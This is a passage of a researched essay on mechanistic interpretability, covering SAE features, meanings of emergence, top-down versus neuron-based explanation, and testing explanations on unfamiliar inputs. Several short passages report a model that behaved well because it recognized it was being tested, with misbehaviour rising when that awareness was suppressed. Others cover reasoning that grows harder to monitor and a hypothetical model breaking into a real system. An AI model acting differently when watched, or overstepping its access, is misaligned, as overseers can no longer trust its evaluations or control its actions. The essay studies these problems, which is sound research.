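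The scores were stable across SAEs trained from different random starting points, so they are not an accident of one SAE. They could still reflect a weakness shared by all SAEs trained on clean text. To test this, researchers could train a new SAE on activations from both clean and misspelt text while leaving the model unchanged. If the extra features mostly disappeared, they came from the old SAE. If they remained, researchers could delete them while the model processes a misspelt question and see whether its answer improves.

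### When a prediction supports an explanation

A successful prediction supports a feature-level explanation only if rival explanations predict something else. A classifier that identifies fish by the fingers holding them should miss fish in a tank, but so should one that relies on the fish being out of the water. Testing the classifier on a photograph of someone holding a fish under water would distinguish the two explanations, because only the first predicts a correct answer.

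A repair test on the unfamiliar input adds evidence. If the explanation predicts failures correctly but the repair doesn't work, the feature may only accompany the real cause, as some of the heads in the bracket networks did. If the repair works but the explanation predicts no other failures, the feature may only be a convenient way to change the output, like the random heads in Alpaca-7B.

Researchers should choose the feature, and the level at which it counts as active, before they look at the results on unfamiliar inputs. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match any list of errors by chance. Predictions based on the feature should also be more accurate than predictions based on the model's own confidence, which is very easy to measure and did almost as well as counterfactual simulation on several tasks.

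Huang and colleagues met most of these conditions, but they moved activations in only one direction, from the unfamiliar run into familiar ones. In the name task, the reverse experiment would insert the value for the correct position from a familiar sentence into a run that gave the wrong name. This would help show whether the position feature or a later step caused the error.

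## Emergence and the limits of explaining a model by its parts

Researchers could check every feature of a network on unfamiliar inputs and still be surprised by what the features do together. People often call such behaviour emergent and conclude that studying the parts cannot explain it. Whether that follows depends on what they mean by "emergent", which has at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of emergence

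A property is strongly emergent if the parts and their arrangement do not determine it. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad described emergent properties as ones that could not be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. He thought the properties of silver chloride might be an example. A network's outputs are not strongly emergent, because the weights and the input determine them. But knowing how a network's features behave "in other wholes" is not enough to predict how it will handle a new combination. Someone who has seen the "red" feature only with circles, and the "square" feature only with blue, can't deduce what the network will do with a red square without also looking at the connections.

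In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau proposed a more modest meaning of emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's small-scale rules and starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. His examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. One pattern that starts with five cells switched on changes for 1,103 steps before it settles, and the known way to find out where it ends up is to run those steps.

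A generalization failure is weakly emergent if researchers can discover it only by running the network on the input. They can still explain it afterwards by following the activations, so weak emergence limits prediction more than explanation. Weak emergence is a matter of degree, since the interference scores in *Adversarial Concept Search* weakly predicted some failures in advance.

William Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997), calls a property of a system emergent if it depends on how its parts are organized. This sense of emergence is the closest to the idea of a faulty combination.

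In the fourth meaning, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition Wei, Tay and colleagues give in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

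This dispute is about differences between models of different sizes, so it does not settle how the parts of any one model produce its behaviour. An ability that improves smoothly with size may depend on an interaction between parts in every model that has it, and one that appears suddenly may come from a single new feature.

### Wimsatt's four conditions

Wimsatt defines emergence by its opposite. A property is a mere aggregate of the parts if it meets four conditions:

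1. It stays the same when parts change places or when equivalent parts replace them.
2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its kind.
3. It stays the same when someone divides the system into groups of parts and puts the groups back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder each other in producing it.

The mass of a pile of stones meets all four for practical purposes. Volume often doesn't, since a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes less than two litres.

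The table applies the conditions to two scores. The first is the score of an additive readout, where each part is a feature's contribution (its value times its weight). The second is the score of the red square, where the two features contribute 2 and 1 separately but −1 together.

| Condition | Additive readout | Red square |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Another feature with the same contribution leaves the score unchanged | Replacing "red" with a feature that also adds 2 but does not clash with "square" changes the score from −1 to 3 |
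| Size | Only the amount changes | Only the amount changes |
| Regrouping | The groups' separate scores add up to the total | The separate scores add up to 3, but the total is −1 |
| No interaction | Interaction of 0 | Interaction of −4 |

The red square's score fails three of the conditions, so it is emergent in Wimsatt's sense. The additive score meets all four, even if one of its features has a bad weight. The distinction disappears if we apply the conditions to the network's answer instead of its score. In the waterbird classifier, adding a forest background changes the answer from "waterbird" to "landbird", which is a change of kind, even though the score is a plain sum. Whether a failure is emergent therefore depends on which property we mean.

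Wimsatt also held that emergence is compatible with explaining a system by its parts. An electronic oscillator produces a regular signal that none of its resistors or capacitors could produce alone, and an engineer can explain the signal from the circuit diagram. Similarly, the contributions of 2 and 1 and the interaction of −4 add up exactly to the red square's score. The failure is emergent, and the features explain it completely, but only if the explanation includes how they affect each other.

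Whether a property counts as an aggregate depends on how someone divides the system into parts. Suppose the parts of the waterbird classifier are the values of its features instead of their contributions. A waterbird in a forest has a bird value of +1 and a background value of −1, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Exchanging the two values gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the first condition fails even though the readout is additive. Wimsatt suggests that people tend to regard a division as natural when it makes more properties look like aggregates, and that they are then tempted to say the system is "nothing but" those parts. Researchers who train a dictionary with a penalty on interactions deliberately look for such a division. A division that works on the training data may not look as natural on unfamiliar inputs.

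### Near-decomposability

A system that is not simply the sum of its parts may still be almost separable into them. Herbert Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he gives the example of a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room becomes nearly uniform within hours, while the differences between rooms last for days. Someone studying one room can therefore ignore the others over a short period, and over a longer one needs only their average temperatures.

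If a network were nearly decomposable, researchers could trace a failure to one group of components and summarize everything else in a few numbers. Simon gave a reason to expect this property in systems that evolve. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts each and are interrupted by telephone calls, which make any unfinished assembly fall apart. One first makes stable units of ten parts and loses little work at each interruption, while the other almost never finishes a watch. Complex things that form in stages in nature should therefore tend to consist of stable units.

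This argument applies poorly to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together and keeps the whole network after every step, so nothing falls apart if a component is unfinished. Other pressures may still produce separable parts. For example, training puts little pressure on a network to connect concepts that never occur together. Researchers can only find out how separable a trained network is by testing it, and they have to test it again on unfamiliar inputs.

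Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give a reason the answer might change. Even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than features. This creates interference weights, which are direct connections between features that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such a connection can be large even if the two features never interact on the training data. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together.

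A network could therefore look nearly decomposable on ordinary text but stop being so on an input that activates both ends of an unused connection. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and rated each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms. Those ratings use familiar data, on which unused connections have no effect, so they can't show which of those connections would cause failures elsewhere.

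Simon added that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without this kind of structure. Published circuits may be biased in the same way, because researchers are more likely to finish and report an analysis when the behaviour separates cleanly from the rest of the model.

### The case for working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should begin with a model's large-scale properties. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe AI models as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections and properties that appear only at a certain level of complexity. This description combines two meanings of emergence, one about organization and one about size,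 and neither rules out explaining a model by its parts. Their better arguments are about whether such an explanation is practical.

One argument against explaining a model by its parts is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. Its proponents reason that if a paragraph captured what the model does, a vastly smaller model could do the same job. This is persuasive against a short explanation of a whole model, but less so against a short explanation of one failure. For example, the fact that a classifier relies on fingers to recognize fish explains a whole class of missed fish, whatever else the classifier has learned.

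They also object that compression discards edge cases, the rare situations that no simple rule covers and where the risks often lie. This is a more serious problem for tracing, because generalization failures are mostly edge cases. The simplified bracket networks left out edge cases in this way.

Hendrycks and Hiscott base the rest of their case on the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the classifier's layers. A pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron in BERT vanished on a different dataset. Researchers took months to find components for a single task in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns to have been "roughly nonexistent". That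 is too harsh, because Huang and colleagues succeeded in predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs. But in two of these examples, the BERT neuron and the Chinchilla components, the explanations themselves failed to generalize.

Their alternative is representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how they are organized. The work on emergent misalignment supports part of this view, because researchers controlled the misbehaviour with a direction they computed by subtracting average activations, without using a feature dictionary.

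However, controlling a behaviour achieves less than finding its cause. In the Haiku case, researchers working from the top down could have found a refusal direction and used it to restore the right answers. But they would not have learned how refusal and harm detection interact, which Anthropic's researchers found only by examining pairs of features.

A reader's comment below the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott describes a possible middle way, which is to explain a model by groups of features. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, 13 of 15 features specific to the fine-tuning had almost no effect when removed. The commenter then grouped features that tended to be active together, and three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. A group could have a larger effect simply because its members' effects add up,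 so this result doesn't yet show that the features work in combination. Comparing each group's effect with the sum of its members' effects would test that.

### Choosing problems before methods

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would work directly on problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI. The team would measure progress with proxy tasks that have an objective result and track the real goal. It did not rule out that the more ambitious programme could succeed with enough time.

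Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing when it was being tested, and when it did, it chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without fully understanding how the model recognizes tests or what it does with that information.

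Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately and sparsely, and now think they should have used proxy tasks from the start. They had predicted that a sparse probe built from SAE features would generalize better than an ordinary probe, because an interpretable classifier should be more robust, but the sparse probe mostly didn't generalize better. Evidently, a classifier built from readable features can still use the wrong ones or weight them badly.

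One objection, raised in a reply to the post, is that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful, so demanding practical results may discourage the most important discoveries. This objection has some force against choosing every project by its expected benefits, but less against proxy tasks, because they can also test a basic theory. In a proxy task for faulty combinations, researchers could withhold some combinations of familiar concepts, predict which ones a model will get wrong, and then score the predictions.

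Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes in December 2026 that the team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on cognition and generalization. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out the steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

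The team also studies models at other levels of abstraction. An investigation of an incident often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context influenced the decision. The answer can be a plan or a sentence in the prompt, which is easier to communicate than a graph of a thousand features. But these higher-level parts can still combine to cause a failure. Suppose an investigator concludes that a model broke into a real system because it mistook the system for a simulation and had instructions to finish no matter what. Either condition might have been harmless alone. The investigator would need to remove each one separately, and then both, as with "red" and "square".

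### The return to neurons

Other researchers became more optimistic about the original programme in late 2026. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, treated separately because the two can have different roles. About 7% of the poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The exact share depends on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single job. In 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in an OpenAI project that Cammarata started.

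Cammarata also reinterprets the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, 99–100% were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. When the model had less capacity, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones. A network with a single car neuron may still fail when the right answer depends on the kind of car.

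*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, another early image model. AlexNet's neurons explained the model less completely and less clearly than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. If architecture matters as much as Cammarata believes, both results could be right.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all their influence.

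AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was deleted, simulating its strong activations from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This last result matters most for generalization because the descriptions worked beyond the observed range of activity.

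A loss of 2.9% is an average, though, and could hide large losses on rare inputs. The results also come from one model. inneratom-ai used the same limit on loss to measure how many neurons 23 models needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number of pairs among those neurons therefore rose from about 98 million to about 41 billion, so anyone looking for a faulty combination has far more candidates to check in the larger model.

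inneratom-ai also found that part of the apparent neatness of expert neurons comes from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons responded to only a few distinct tokens largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Nobody has yet checked whether this is true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, studied neurons by what they add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John", so someone relying on it would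 have missed the connection.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A failure of recall could therefore involve many components and still be easy to interpret, which is more encouraging than the thousands of small arithmetic rules in Llama 3 8B. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

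### Whether a complete list would be enough

Suppose researchers had a correct description of every neuron in a network. The network's failure on red squares would have to show up somewhere in that list if an MLP layer caused it, because everything in such a layer except its neurons is a weighted sum, and weighted sums create no interactions. For example, a single ReLU neuron could compute

c = max(0, a + b − 1),

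where a and b are the strengths of "red" and "square". Like the feature c in the alternative dictionary, it is active only on red squares, and with a weight of −4 it produces the whole interaction. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums and so can compute an interaction even more directly.

The best argument for using neurons as the units of explanation is that an interaction between two features can turn out to be the activity of one neuron, which researchers can switch off to test the explanation. But a list of MLP neurons doesn't cover interactions in attention layers, and the Haiku failure arose in an attention layer.

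Describing such a neuron correctly is also hard. Neuron c is inactive on red circles, blue circles and blue squares. Training on these would not correct it, because an inactive ReLU neuron receives no updates. An agent that described neurons using text or pictures like the training data would never see it active and would report that it does nothing. In a real network, the same neuron might also have a familiar function, so its description could be accurate on every known example and still omit the cause of the failure.

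Researchers could look at the neuron's connections instead of its activity and see that it takes input from "red" and "square" and inhibits acceptance. But in a large model, they would have to pick out these connections from the many interference weights that look like functional ones. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the neurons could all be free of superposition while the signals between them still interfere.

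*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that one can know what each steering vector does separately and still be unable to predict what they do together. Hewitt trained two vectors that each made a language model perform a different task. Adding both made it perform a third, unrelated task. In another experiment, a single vector made the model perform four different tasks at four different strengths.

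These vectors were optimized to behave this way, so they don't show how often a model's own features do. Hewitt fairly replies that nobody has precisely defined which vectors count as natural, but frequency still matters here. The SAE features that Ma and colleagues tested on ordinary prompts hardly interacted, so strongly non-additive responses may be rare on familiar text. Their rate on unfamiliar inputs is unknown.

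For this reason, testingthewaters argues that the choice of dataset determines how hard interpretation is. A theory's value comes from predicting what happens in new situations, so the prompts and documents behind the neuron results matter as much as the percentages. The reply suggests testing the methods on random strings of words, glitch tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone who has only read the prompt.

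Most of these are unusual kinds of text. To study faulty combinations, researchers would also need prompts that pair ordinary concepts in ways the training data lacks. They could then ask three judges to predict which answers will be wrong. The first would see only the prompts, the second would also see descriptions of the active neurons, and the third would see the prompts, the descriptions and the connections between those neurons. Comparing their predictions would show how much of any advantage comes from the list of parts and how much from their arrangement.
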